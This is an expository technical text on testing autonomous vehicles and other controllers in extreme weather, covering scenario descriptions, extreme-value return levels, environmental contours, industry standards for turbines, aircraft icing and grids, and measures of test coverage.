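Scenic picks random values for the first three variables, calculates the depth and discards any scene with less than 5 centimetres of water. The last line passes the depth to the simulator, which needs its own model of what water does to tyres and cameras. More lines would place the two cars and set the lights. A search algorithm can pick the values instead, and researchers used one to test TaxiNet, a system that steers taxiing aircraft.

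`Range` draws 95 millimetres of rain an hour as often as 15, although light rain is far more common. The depth requirement skews the scenes further towards heavy rain, because at 15 millimetres an hour water collects only if the drain is more than 62.5% blocked. This skew is useful for finding failures, but the share of runs that fail would not be an estimate of the share of real storms in which the car fails.

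### Where descriptions go wrong

Some descriptions are too coarse. "Heavy rain" covers everything from 7.6 to 50 millimetres an hour. With the drain half blocked, an hour of rain at the lower rate leaves the dip dry, while an hour at the higher rate fills it to 30 centimetres. A test report that records only "heavy rain, passed" could refer to either. Finer rain classes would help, but they still would not specify the state of the drain.

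Other descriptions treat connected variables as independent. If a tester sampled water depth separately from the other variables, some scenes would have 50 centimetres of water two minutes into a storm, when the formula gives only about 3 centimetres even for the heaviest rain and the most blocked drain. These impossible scenes waste time, and a failure in one may lead engineers to fix a problem that no car will encounter.

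*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) addresses this problem for automated trains. The usual method is to fill in a table of probabilities for every combination of conditions. A table for the road surface that covers five rain classes, three levels of fog and twelve months needs 180 rows, and adding another rain class would mean revising it. Wiesbrock instead asks engineers how common each condition is on its own and has them describe the connections as functions, such as "it is warmer in summer". Software then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

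This makes a large model easier to maintain, but engineers still have to know which connections exist. The Scenic program above leaves out two, because it draws the drain's blockage independently of the season and recent weather. Leaves block drains in autumn, and the drains in Atlanta had clogged during a dry spell.

Wiesbrock also wants test cases to appear in the same proportions as in real operation, because the mix affects the measured accuracy. For example, if a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, a tester with mostly cat pictures might measure an accuracy of 94%, while another with mostly dog pictures might measure 86%. Realistic proportions give the right overall accuracy, but they leave very few tests in rare weather, just as ordinary mileage does. A tester can instead run many more flood tests and correct for this afterwards, provided there is a reasonable estimate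 of how rare floods are.

Many descriptions also treat the weather as constant. Suppose the rain stops when the dip with the half-blocked drain contains 40 centimetres of water. The drain lowers the water by 20 centimetres an hour, so the road stays flooded for most of the next two hours while the sky clears. A test library that always pairs floods with rain would omit this case, and a controller that relies on rainfall to suspect a flood would have no warning.

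Duration also matters for ISO's example limit of two minutes of heavy rain. If the car needs 40 seconds to find a safe place and stop, it has to start looking within 80 seconds of the rain becoming heavy. A tester can check this only if the heavy rain begins during the run. The fifth layer of the PEGASUS model can describe conditions that change within a scenario, but the tester has to choose to include the change.

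Finally, the list may omit an important attribute. PAS 1883 leaves hail, freezing rain and surface temperature as optional extras, although the last two help determine whether a wet road turns to ice. ASAM's *8.1 Domain model introduction* (2026), part of the specification for the OpenSCENARIO language, acknowledges that "no committee can predict all possible actors, actions, and fields". ASAM lets users add their own, but users must first know what to add.

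DGITM acknowledges that generating scenarios, however many, cannot verify that the designers have included everything foreseeable. Records from outside the test programme can reveal some of the gaps. PAS 1883 mentions drainage in a note on how roads flood but has no attribute for a blocked drain, which doubled the depth of the water in the example above. An engineer who read a newspaper report on the Atlanta storm could have known to add that attribute.

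## Choosing how extreme the test conditions should be

The flooded-road scenario allowed 10 to 100 millimetres of rain an hour, and the upper limit was a guess. Too low a limit, such as 60, could leave out storms that cars will encounter, and with too high a limit, such as 300, most runs would cover storms that the city may never have. Engineers who design bridges and dams set such limits by deciding what chance of worse weather they will accept, then using weather records to find the rainfall that has that chance of being exceeded.

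Suppose a robotaxi company accepts a 5% chance that, over ten years in one city, an hour of rain will be heavier than anything it tested. That is about 0.51% a year, so the company needs to test up to the hourly rainfall with a return period of about 195 years. Testing only up to the 100-year level would leave nearly twice the chance it accepted.

The 5% is a judgement about harm and cost and cannot be derived from weather records. Once the company has written it down, a regulator can dispute it more easily than a bare figure of 100 millimetres.

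### Fitting a curve to the worst hour of each year

Few places have 195 years of rainfall records, so engineers extrapolate from shorter ones. They take the largest value from each year and fit a *generalised extreme value* (GEV) distribution to these maxima. The choice of curve comes from a mathematical result. The maximum of many similar and roughly independent values tends towards a GEV distribution, if it settles into any fixed shape at all, whatever the distribution of the individual values. The chance that a year's maximum is no more than x is:

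F(x) = exp(−[1 + k(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/k))

The location μ sets where typical yearly maxima lie, and the scale σ sets how much they vary. The shape k controls how likely the most extreme values are. If k is positive, the maxima have no upper limit and very large values are relatively likely. If k is negative, the maxima cannot exceed μ − σ/k, which often suits temperature. As k approaches zero, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)), known as the Gumbel distribution.

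The T-year return level is the value that a year's maximum has a 1/T chance of exceeding. Setting F(x) to 1 − 1/T and solving for x gives:

x_T = μ + (σ/k) × [(−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−k) − 1]

Here are twenty invented values for the wettest hour of each year at the flooded dip, in millimetres and sorted by size:

14, 16, 17, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 27, 28, 29, 31, 33, 35, 38, 42, 47, 59

A common fitting method, L-moments, matches the curve to three weighted averages of the sorted values. It gives μ = 22.8, σ = 8.0 and k = 0.12. The return levels follow from the formula, and the water depths from the earlier model of the dip:

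| Return period | Rain in one hour | Water in the dip, clean drain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 43 mm | 3 cm |
| 100 years | 72 mm | 32 cm |
| 195 years | 82 mm | 42 cm |

These figures are very uncertain. A standard approximation gives the 100-year level a standard error of about 22 millimetres and a 90% confidence range of roughly 44 to 118 millimetres. Across that range, the result in the dip varies from a 4-centimetre puddle to water 60 centimetres deep and spilling over. With twenty years of data, a tester can't tell which of these a 100-year storm would produce. Eighty years of similar data would halve the standard error and narrow the range to about 56 to 92 millimetres.

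The largest value strongly influences the fit. If a clerk had entered the 59-millimetre hour as 5.9, the maximum for that year would have been the next-wettest hour, with 24 millimetres. The 100-year level would then fall from 72 to 56 millimetres, and the water in the dip from 32 to 16 centimetres. The National Weather Service's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar error, which staff found while revising rainfall statistics for the US East Coast. A gauge in Murfreesboro, North Carolina, had measured 11.10 inches on one day during Hurricane Floyd in 1999, but the archive had 1.10.

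A single curve can also be misleading if the maxima come from different kinds of storm. In a city where thunderstorms cause most yearly maxima and hurricanes cause a few, the fitted curve mainly describes thunderstorms, even though the 195-year storm is probably a hurricane.

Testers rarely need to do the fitting themselves. The US weather agency NOAA publishes rainfall estimates for many durations and return periods. NOAA says its planned new edition, Atlas 15, will cover storms lasting from 5 minutes to 60 days, with yearly chances from 63% down to 0.1%. The pilot edition for Montana included 90% confidence ranges. Where the range is wide, a tester can simulate the top of it as well as the central estimate, since one more run of the flooded road at 118 millimetres takes only a minute. Testers can also reduce the uncertainty by borrowing records from similar places, as the megaflood researchers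 did, or by simulating many more winters, as the Met Office did.

### When the climate changes

The fit treats all twenty years as samples from one unchanging climate, but a warmer atmosphere can hold about 7% more water for each degree Celsius of warming. If every storm at the dip became 10% wetter, μ and σ would both rise by 10%, and the 100-year level would rise from 72 to 79 millimetres. The return period of an hour with 72 millimetres would fall from 100 years to about 62.

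Statisticians can let μ depend on the year, for example μ = a + b × year. Each return level then needs a date, such as "the 100-year level in 2026". But they must then estimate a fourth number, b, from the same twenty values, which widens the confidence range further. A short record may contain a real trend that no statistical test can distinguish from chance.

The National Weather Service is making this change in Atlas 15, which will account for trends over time. In May 2026 it expected to release preliminary estimates for the contiguous United States by September. The Montana pilot had two volumes, one of present-day estimates and one of climate model projections, but later NOAA slides describe a full release with a single volume of present-day estimates. A company that plans to run a controller until 2040 may therefore have to add its own allowance for future rainfall.

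### Combinations of equal rarity

A return level describes one variable at a time, but a house's heat loss depends on both cold and wind. Combining the coldest day in 50 years with the windiest would test a condition that occurs about once in 900,000 years if cold and wind are independent. In many places it is even rarer, because the coldest nights tend to be clear and calm. But combining the coldest day with ordinary wind may make the test too easy.

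*Environmental contours* are a way to find combinations that are all equally rare. Designers of ships and offshore platforms use them for wave height and wave period. Mackay and Haselsteiner (2020), in *Marginal and total exceedance probabilities of environmental contours*, describe the most common method, the *inverse first-order reliability method* (IFORM). For cold and wind, it works like this:

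1. Fit a distribution to daily temperature, and another to wind speed at each temperature.
2. Convert the two into independent variables, u₁ and u₂, that each follow the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a temperature is colder than 97.7% of days, for example, its u₁ is 2.
3. Choose the chance α of exceeding the contour on any one day. Fifty winters of 90 days make 4,500 days, so α is 1/4,500.
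4. Find β, the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with chance α. Here it is 3.51.
5. Draw a circle of radius β around the origin, and convert its points back into temperatures and wind speeds.

The probability of falling on the far side of a line tangent to the circle is α, wherever the line touches. In this sense, all points on the contour are equally rare.

Suppose winter days average 2 °C and 6 metres per second of wind, with standard deviations of 5 °C and 2 metres per second. Both follow bell curves, and milder days are windier, with a correlation of 0.4. At temperature T and wind speed W, the house needs (20 − T) × (0.12 + 0.008W) kilowatts of heat. With these invented numbers, the contour gives:

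| Condition | Temperature | Wind | Heat needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest point on the contour | −15.6 °C | 3.2 m/s | 5.2 kW |
| 30 degrees round the circle | −13.2 °C | 6.8 m/s | 5.8 kW |
| 45 degrees round the circle | −10.4 °C | 8.6 m/s | 5.7 kW |
| Windiest point on the contour | 9.0 °C | 13.0 m/s | 2.5 kW |
| Both extremes at once (far outside the contour) | −15.6 °C | 13.0 m/s | 8.0 kW |

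A 5.5-kilowatt heating system would pass on the coldest day and fail on a day that is 2.4 °C milder but windier. A designer who combined both extremes would buy an 8-kilowatt system for weather that, according to this model, will never happen.

An important weakness of IFORM is that it treats the boundary between safe and failing conditions as a straight line after the conversion in step 2. If the boundary actually curves away from the origin, the method overstates the risk, which errs on the side of caution, but it understates the risk if the boundary curves around the origin, where failures can occur in several directions at once.

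Other contours count every condition outside the curve as an exceedance, which makes them safe for any boundary but much larger. Mackay and Haselsteiner calculated that a 50-year contour of one such type, for two variables measured every three hours, passes through points with a single-variable return period of 635 years. With four variables, that return period is 10,950 years. *Deriving environmental contours from highest density regions* (2017) presents another large contour, which is deliberately independent of any particular structure. That contour's wave height was 10.2% above the IFORM value in one comparison.

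"50-year conditions" can mean quite different tests depending on the method used to derive them, so a report should name the method. Mackay and Haselsteiner conclude that choosing a method requires some understanding of where the structure fails. Naval architects usually have that understanding because they can use physics to predict roughly how a hull responds to waves. With a learned driving controller, the purpose of the test is often to find out where it fails.

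### How long the weather lasts and what came before

Two equally hot days can test a controller very differently, depending on the days before them. Suppose an office building cools itself from a tank that stores 100 kilowatt-hours of cooling. A hot afternoon uses 70, and on a warm night the chiller can put back only 45. The tank starts the first afternoon at 100, the second at 75 and the third at 50, so it runs out during the third afternoon. A controller would pass a test on any one of these days if the tank started full. Test periods for building controllers often cover whole weeks of peak season, which gives such shortages time to develop.

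Duration is fairly easy to add to a return level. Engineers can fit the same type of GEV curve to each year's hottest three-day average instead of its hottest day. They can also fit separate curves for rain over 15 minutes, an hour and a day, because a short burst may overwhelm a street drain while a wet week may flood a river.

The order of events is harder to capture. Rain that would soak into soft ground runs off frozen ground and can cause a flood. If the same rain comes before the frost, the result is ice. A daily table of rainfall and temperature could give similar weekly totals for both sequences, but the first tests whether a car recognises deep water and the second tests whether it can brake on ice. A fit to rainfall maxima would also miss the dry spell that let drains clog in Atlanta, because it ignores the weeks before each storm.

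Climate researchers use the term *compound events* for conditions that, together or one after another, cause more harm than any of them would alone. A tester can find them by asking what the controller's surroundings store, such as heat in walls, charge in batteries, water in soil, and debris in drains. The test needs a starting level for each of these, as well as weather. Simulators are likely to default to the easiest levels, such as a full battery and a clean drain.

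### Wind turbines: gusts with the controller running

Three industries already require tests in prescribed extreme weather. The standard for wind turbines, IEC 61400-1, covers control and protection functions as well as towers and blades, according to IEC's *Wind energy generation systems*. It lists *design load cases*, each of which combines an operating mode, a wind condition and a type of load, as DTU's *The IEC 61400-1 turbine safety standard* explains. The type can be an ultimate load, which could break the turbine at once, or a fatigue load, which wears it out.

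Hansen, Thomsen and colleagues (2015), in *Design Load Basis for onshore turbines*, turned the standard's third edition into 1,880 simulations, which cover 259 hours of turbine time. A few of the cases show how they work:

| Case | Turbine | Weather and faults | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Generating | Gust that also changes direction | 3 |
| 2.3 | Generating | Gust, with the grid connection lost at three different moments | 9 |
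| 3.2 | Starting up | Gust, with the start at four different moments | 16 |
| 6.1 | Parked | 50-year wind, almost head-on | 12 |
| 6.2 | Parked, no grid connection | 50-year wind from 24 directions | 24 |

Case 6.2 is a compound event, a storm combined with a loss of power, because storms can bring down power lines. A turbine without power cannot turn to face the wind, so designers have to assume that the wind may come from any direction. The standard classes this combination as abnormal, so designers multiply the resulting loads by a safety factor of 1.1, compared with 1.35 for case 6.1.

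In these simulations, the controller adjusts the angle of the blades, and in the grid-loss cases it has to shut the turbine down before the rotor spins too fast. The different start times matter because a controller halfway through starting up may react worse to a gust than one running normally. A robotaxi test could similarly start the cloudburst before, during and after a left turn.

In the case 1.4 gust, the wind speed rises by 15 metres per second in 10 seconds. The wind also changes direction during the rise, by 72 degrees if its initial speed was 10 metres per second. The standard's extreme conditions are meant to recur about once in 50 years. *Extreme coherent gusts with direction change* (Hannesdóttir, Verelst and Urbán, 2023) checks this gust against measurements from a coastal site in Denmark.

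The researchers selected 92 large gusts from 10.25 years of data and described each by its rise in speed, its change in direction and its duration. About nine such gusts occurred each year, so a 50-year gust is about one in 450 of them. They fitted a curve to each variable, measured the correlations between the variables, and built a three-dimensional 50-year surface using one of the contour methods that give larger, more cautious results. The standard's gust lay well outside this surface, with a return period of about 460 years.

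They then simulated 3,219 gusts from the 50-year surface on a model of a 10-megawatt turbine. The highest loads were 20% to 74% above those from the standard's gust. The gust that put the highest load on the tower base raised the wind speed by only 10.3 metres per second and changed its direction by 15 degrees, but it did so in 4.4 seconds. The standard's gust was about nine times rarer than intended, yet it did not produce the highest loads because its rise time was fixed at 10 seconds.

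The worst gust also depended on the controller. Hannesdóttir and colleagues repeated the simulations with and without a yaw controller, which turns the turbine to face the wind. The controller waits until the average misalignment over two minutes is too large, then turns the turbine by about 0.4 degrees a second, so it can do almost nothing about a 10-second gust. Without the controller, the gust that bent the blades most took 397 seconds to build up. With it, the turbine could follow slow gusts, so the worst gust took only 4 seconds to build up, and the highest twisting load at the blade root was 38% lower. If a manufacturer updates its yaw software, the old list of worst gusts may be out of date even if the weather hasn't changed.

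The study covers one site and one turbine model, and it says commercial controllers will probably react differently. *Probabilistic treatment of IEC 61400-1 standard based extreme wind events* (Bierbooms and Veldkamp) reviews a procedure for estimating the standard's gusts and proposes corrections that make this one larger. The two results conflict on whether the prescribed gust is too strong or too weak for its stated return period, but neither supports relying on a single fixed gust.

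The standard also allows a controller to pass if it protects the turbine by cutting output on hot afternoons, when people want the most electricity for air conditioning. IEC (2025) clarified that turbines must be able to generate at up to 40 °C but need not produce full power at that temperature.

### Aircraft icing: the drops outside the envelope

To get an aircraft approved for flight in icing conditions, its maker must show that it can operate safely in a prescribed range of cloud conditions, called an icing envelope. The original US envelope is in Appendix C of Part 25, the standard for large aircraft. For widespread layered clouds, the envelope covers drops with a mean effective diameter of up to 40 micrometres, over a standard distance of 17.4 nautical miles (32 kilometres).

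On 31 October 1994, an ATR 72 turboprop crashed near Roselawn, Indiana. Investigators found that freezing drizzle, whose drops are larger than those in Appendix C, had formed a ridge of ice on top of the wing. The ridge was behind the inflatable boots that break ice off the front edge and ahead of the ailerons, which control roll. It contributed to a roll that the pilots had not commanded. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledged in *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase* (2014) that regulators had never required manufacturers to show that an aircraft could fly safely in freezing drizzle or freezing rain. The FAA published the new envelope, Appendix O, twenty years after the crash.

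eCFR's *Appendix O to Part 25* defines two kinds of cloud:

| | Freezing drizzle | Freezing rain |
|---|---|---|
| Largest drops | 100 to 500 micrometres | Over 500 micrometres |
| Altitude | Up to 22,000 feet | Up to 12,000 feet |
| Greatest depth of the icing layer | 12,000 feet | 7,000 feet |
| Standard distance | 17.4 nautical miles | 17.4 nautical miles |

For other distances, engineers multiply the water content by S = 1.266 − 0.213 log₁₀(H), where H is the distance in nautical miles. A 50-nautical-mile cloud has only about 10% less water per cubic metre than the standard one, so an aircraft crossing it collects much more ice.

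The envelope also includes the ice that builds up before the aircraft gets clear. An aircraft that must leave these conditions has to cope with any ice it already carries from ordinary clouds, the ice that forms before detection, and another two minutes of ice while the crew arranges a way out with air traffic control. It must then cross one more cloud of each kind. If the aircraft is circling while it waits to land, the exposure can last up to 45 minutes. Ice builds up throughout this sequence, so a slow detector makes every later stage harder.

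In this test, the controller has to recognise the regime. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supercooled large drop icing conditions* (2022) requires an aircraft to have a way to detect Appendix O conditions if it is not approved to stay in them.

Appendix O also has weaknesses. The FAA kept the 17.4-mile distance because designers already knew it from Appendix C. It applied the new flight requirements only to aircraft below 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) and to those with reversible controls, in which air pressure on a control surface can move the pilot's controls. Heavier aircraft had no record of accidents in such icing, so the expected costs of including them exceeded the benefits. The US accident investigators and the European and Canadian regulators were among those who questioned the weight limit. An accident-free record is reasonable evidence about existing aircraft but weak evidence about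 a new design with a different wing, for which the FAA can set special conditions.

Recreating the weather is also difficult. The FAA accepted that few validated tools existed for freezing rain and that the wind tunnels it had reviewed could not spray the required mixture of small and large drops. It didn't require flight tests in natural conditions, which are hard to find. Hood and Douglas of Boeing write in *Research Needs for Appendix O Supercooled Large Drop Icing* that validated tools are still lacking. Manufacturers therefore rely on comparisons with older aircraft, which don't work for novel designs.

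### Power grids: three days of heat or cold

NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* (TPL-008-1) requires planners to simulate one extreme heat event and one extreme cold event for each zone of the North American grid, such as New England or Florida, at least once every five years. NERC, which writes the grid's reliability standards, adopted it in December 2024.

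Planners choose the events from at least 40 years of temperature records. For heat, they average the daily maximum over three days and across the zone, and for cold they do the same with the daily minimum. Each event must be among the 20 most extreme in the record. If those 20 are separate events, the mildest one allowed has a return period of only about two years. It could be rarer if one long heat wave takes several of the 20 places. Planners can comply by picking any of the 20, although the most extreme event is a much harder test than the twentieth.

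Because the climate is warming, the hottest events will tend to come from recent years and the coldest from the early part of the record. A severe freeze remains possible, but planners may be tempted to choose a milder cold event because the worst ones look out of date.

In each simulation, planners first run the grid with everything working. Then they remove single components, such as a generator or a power line, and certain pairs, such as two lines on the same towers. The grid must not become unstable or have failures that spread. TPL-008-1 also sets when planners may put stability ahead of serving every customer. In the main test case, they may not normally cut off customers to keep the grid stable while everything is working. They may do so after a component is lost, but if only one is lost and the cuts are part of a plan to fix the problem, they must document the alternatives they considered.

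Planners must include in the simulation the equipment that protection systems and other controls are "expected to automatically disconnect". This assumes that the controls act as intended. If a badly set controller would disconnect a healthy generator in the cold, the simulation will show the problem only if someone has modelled that behaviour. The turbine cases simulate the controller's response, whereas here that response is largely an input.

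TPL-008-1 is too new to have a record of failures, but the Texas freeze of February 2021 shows the danger of judging severity by temperature alone. The cold reduced gas production and disabled power plants just as people needed more heat, and the grid operator cut power to millions of customers. Under TPL-008-1, planners must adjust demand and generation for the temperature, but they supply the forecasts of both. If they assume nearly every plant will keep running, the test can be too easy even at the right temperature.

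Grid planners must also run a harder version of the test, with a change to generation, demand or power transfers. If the grid fails the main test with everything working or after losing a single component, planners have to write a plan to correct it. If it fails only the harder version, they have to document possible remedies but need not adopt any.

### The rarest weather may not be the hardest

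All these methods rank weather by how rarely it occurs. This works well for a sea wall, because a higher wave is nearly always worse. But a controller changes its behaviour with the conditions, so rarer weather may not be harder for it to handle.

Suppose a robotaxi company suspends service whenever rain exceeds 50 millimetres an hour. If the rule works, no cars will be driving in the 100-year storm of 72 millimetres. They will still be driving when 45 millimetres falls in an hour, which has a return period of about 11 years on the fitted curve. If debris has blocked half the drain, that storm leaves 25 centimetres of water in the dip, compared with 32 centimetres in the 100-year storm with a clean drain. The more common storm therefore produces almost as deep a flood, with passengers in the cars.

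Perception can fail in the middle of the range too. A car may drive safely through 3 centimetres of water and recognise 50 centimetres as a flood, but mistake 20 centimetres for a wet road. Tests at the two ends would miss this failure. Testing with environmental contours has the same problem, because engineers usually test only points on the curve and assume that the milder conditions inside it are safe.

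Some prescribed tests already allow for this. The turbine simulations of the gust with a change of direction use wind speeds near the speed at which the turbine reaches full power, because some of the highest blade loads occur there. A list of offshore turbine load cases published by BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, tells designers to consider the wind speeds within each range that are worst for their design. The FAA rejected a method for finding the worst icing because it implied that one condition would be severe for every aircraft, whatever its ice protection.

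A return level is still useful for setting the upper limit of the test conditions. For the flooded road, the limit might be 82 millimetres of rain an hour, or more to allow for the short record. The controller could fail at any intensity below the limit, so the tests have to cover the whole range up to it.

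## Measuring which conditions have been tested

*Coverage* is the share of a defined set of conditions, combinations or behaviours that the tests have reached. A company that reports 10,000 simulated runs has not reported its coverage, because all 10,000 could have simulated dry afternoons.

In 2015 Alexander, Hawkins and Rae at the University of York proposed *situation coverage*, the share of listed situations in which testers have placed a robot or vehicle. According to de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, the York researchers wanted the measure to be a percentage and wanted testers to be able to reach 100% in practice. Miles driven can't be expressed as a percentage because they have no upper limit. Neither can the number of failures found, because nobody knows the total number of failures.

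Every percentage needs a list to count against, and different lists give very different results. This invented example uses eight conditions on a city's roads:

| Condition | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Day | Low sun | Dusk | Night |
| Rain | None | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
| Speed limit | 10 mph | 20 mph | 30 mph | 40 mph or more |
| Water across the lane | None | Under 2 cm | 2 to 5 cm | Over 5 cm |
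| Vehicle behind | None | Over 4 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | Under 2 seconds |
| Temperature | Over 10 °C | 4 to 10 °C | 0 to 4 °C | Below 0 °C |
| Wind | Calm | Breeze | Strong | Gale |
| Road shape | Straight | Bend | Junction | Dip |

There are 4^8 = 65,536 full combinations. At a minute each, a simulator would take 45 days to run them.

Suppose the controller has one serious fault. On slow roads it stops the car for any deep water. On roads of 40 mph or more, where a stationary car might be hit from behind, its engineers programmed it to stop only if the sensor readings are clear. The readings are clear enough in darkness or heavy rain alone, but not in both together, and then the car drives into the water. The fault therefore appears only when night, heavy rain, a fast road and deep water in the lane occur together.

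### Each value at least once

The simplest measure is the share of single values tested. Eight conditions with four levels each give 8 × 4 = 32 values. Four tests can cover all of them, because the first can use level 1 of every condition, the second level 2, and so on.

*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues) calculates that if every condition has v levels, the v tests guarantee coverage of only 1/v^(t−1) of all combinations of t values. In the example, that is 25% of pairs and 1.6% of four-way combinations.

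The fourth test would include the dangerous combination only because all four of the combination's values happen to be at level 4. If the tester had shuffled the levels between the tests, the chance of including it would have been 1 in 64. The fourth test also includes frost, a gale and a vehicle close behind, so a failure would not show which conditions caused it.

A tester can also start from a normal day and change one condition at a time, which Kuhn and colleagues call base-choice testing. This takes 1 + 8 × 3 = 25 tests and covers 44% of pairs. If the normal day has every condition at level 1, none of the 25 tests combines two difficult conditions. A controller could pass separate tests for night, heavy rain, fast roads and deep water without providing any evidence of how it handles two of them together.

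### Combinations of two, three or four values

A stronger measure counts combinations of t values. For n conditions with v levels each:

t-way coverage = combinations tested / (C(n, t) × v^t)

C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t conditions from n. Eight conditions form C(8, 2) = 28 pairs. With four levels per condition, each pair has 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 448. One test covers 28 of these combinations, one for each pair.

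A suite that covers every t-way combination is a *covering array*. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that the smallest possible size is generally unknown. For this example, known designs from the theory of experiments give an upper limit:

| What the suite covers | Combinations | Fewest tests conceivable | Tests in a known design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value | 32 | 4 | 4 |
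| Every pair | 448 | 16 | 32 |
| Every triple | 3,584 | 64 | 256 |
| Every four-way combination | 17,920 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Everything | 65,536 | 65,536 | 65,536 |

The 32-test suite covers every pair twice, but it can still miss the fault. Consider four tests:

| Test | Light | Rain | Speed limit | Water | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Night | Heavy | 40 mph or more | None | Pass |
| B | Night | Heavy | 20 mph | Over 5 cm | Pass |
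| C | Night | None | 40 mph or more | Over 5 cm | Pass |
| D | Day | Heavy | 40 mph or more | Over 5 cm | Pass |

These tests include every pair and every triple of the four dangerous values, but no test combines all four. Light, rain, speed limit and water have 256 possible combinations, and 32 tests can cover at most 32 of them. If the tester assigns the levels at random, the 32-test suite has at most a 1 in 8 chance of finding the fault.

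A suite could omit only the 256 full combinations that contain all four dangerous values and run the other 65,280 of 65,536. It would cover every pair and every triple but never test those four values together. Its four-way coverage would be 99.99%.

"Pair coverage" can also refer to two different figures, and a company could truthfully report either. In a small example from Kuhn and colleagues, four tests of four yes-or-no variables include 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. But the tests include all four combinations of values for only two of the six pairs of variables, or 33%.

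Testers can often raise combination coverage by adding to an existing test suite. Kuhn and colleagues measured a suite of over 7,000 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables. Engineers had not designed the suite to cover combinations, but it tested every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables. Software can list the missing combinations and add tests for them.

The number of values to combine depends on how many factors together trigger a fault. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that all or nearly all known failures involve no more than six. It therefore recommends covering four-way to six-way combinations, though it says this cannot guarantee finding every defect. In the example, a simulator would take about 17 hours to run the 1,024 four-way tests, so there is little reason to stop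 at pairs. On a test track that can stage four floods a day, the same tests would take 256 days, compared with eight for the pairs.

This rule may not carry over to learned controllers. Programmers typically write conditions that use a few variables, but a neural network can combine thousands of inputs in one decision. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) warns that networks used to detect objects can react very differently to slightly different weather, which makes it hard to argue that sampled tests cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). Passing a test with 6 centimetres of water counts as testing "over 5 cm" but may reveal little about how the controller would perform in 20 centimetres.

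### More tests where the danger is greater

Ordinary t-way coverage asks for one test of each combination, however dangerous it is. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, let experts give each value a weight. The weight of a combination is usually the product of the weights of its values, and it sets how many tests must include that combination. For combinations of k values:

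k-projection coverage = Σ min(tests with the combination, its weight) / Σ its weight

Both sums run over every possible combination of k values. If all weights are 1, this is the same as t-way coverage.

Suppose the tester gives night, heavy rain, fast roads and deep water a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1. With k = 2, each pair of these dangerous values must appear together in nine tests, and the total requirement rises from 448 to 696. All nine tests of night with heavy rain could still be on slow roads, so the tests could miss the fault. With k = 4, the combination of all four dangerous values needs 81 tests. Varying the water depth across these tests would also help compensate for the coarse levels.

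Cheng and colleagues also let experts exclude impossible combinations. In one of their examples, six data points cover 3 of 27 classes, or 11%. A rule that excludes six classes raises coverage to 14% without any new tests.

Excluding impossible weather is reasonable, but it can hide a gap if the excluded conditions can actually occur. A tester might exclude any water in the lane when there is no rain, which would remove three of the 448 pairs. But a burst water main can flood a lane without rain, and a flood can outlast the storm that caused it. A coverage report should therefore list the excluded combinations as well as the percentage.

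Combining only a few values at a time keeps the method manageable as the list of conditions grows. Twenty conditions with three levels each have almost 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (Cheng and colleagues print 10,260 for the triples, which leaves out a factor of three.) Cheng and colleagues prove that finding the smallest suite is NP-complete for triples, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their software adds scenarios step by step, choosing those that raise coverage most.

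### The largest untested gap

Levels hide the distances between tests. Suppose a company tests the flooded dip with 0, 1, 4 and 50 centimetres of water. It has covered all four levels, but nothing between 4 and 50 centimetres. The measure that reveals this is:

largest gap = the maximum, over all conditions x, of the distance from x to the nearest test

Here it is 23 centimetres, at a depth of 27 centimetres. A test at that depth would halve the gap to 11.5.

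The number of tests this method needs grows quickly with the number of conditions. Suppose the tester rescales all eight conditions to run from 0 to 1 and wants every point within 1/8 of some test on each condition. This takes at least 4^8 tests, the same 65,536 as before. Halving the distance multiplies the number by 256, to almost 17 million. Testers can use the method for two or three conditions at a time, such as rain, depth and speed.

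The result also depends on the distance measure, which determines whether 10 centimetres of water counts as a bigger difference than 10 miles an hour. If distance is the number of conditions that differ, the dangerous combination could be only one condition away from each of tests A to D, all of which the controller passed.

De Gelder and colleagues' review describes distances between runs that compare the vehicles' paths, or features such as braking, instead of the settings. Two runs with 19 and 21 centimetres of water would then be far apart if the car stopped in one and drove on in the other. Some of these distances can be calculated only after the runs, so they can't guide the first choice of tests.

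### Weighting conditions by exposure

Another option is to weight each combination by its exposure:

exposure-weighted coverage = exposure of the tested combinations / exposure of all combinations

If a dangerous combination of conditions occurs 0.01% of the time, a test suite that includes everything else covers 99.99% of operating time. The missing 0.01% is about 53 minutes a year for one car in continuous use, but over 2,600 hours a year for a fleet of 3,000. The coverage percentage is useful as a warning of how much time the fleet will spend in untested conditions, but it is a poor guide to what to test next because it always favours common weather.

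Weighting conditions by expected failures would correct this. In the earlier example, about half the car's failures happened in floods, which made up 0.1% of its driving. A test suite without floods would score 99.9% when weighted by exposure but only about 50% when weighted by expected failures. However, calculating the second score requires failure rates, which the tests are supposed to measure, so in practice testers would have to use a judgement about harm instead.

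Exposure may be known only roughly. De Gelder and colleagues explain in their review that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, sorts situations into exposure classes that differ by a factor of ten. If an engineer puts night-time floods in the wrong class, the weight given to them will be wrong by about a factor of ten.

### The limits of the ODD

*ODD boundary coverage* is the share of the ODD's limits that tests have reached. A talk of the same name (Learnout, 2026), given by the head of a company that makes software for this purpose, contrasts it with the volume of testing. A thousand runs in light rain do not increase coverage if the limit is heavy rain.

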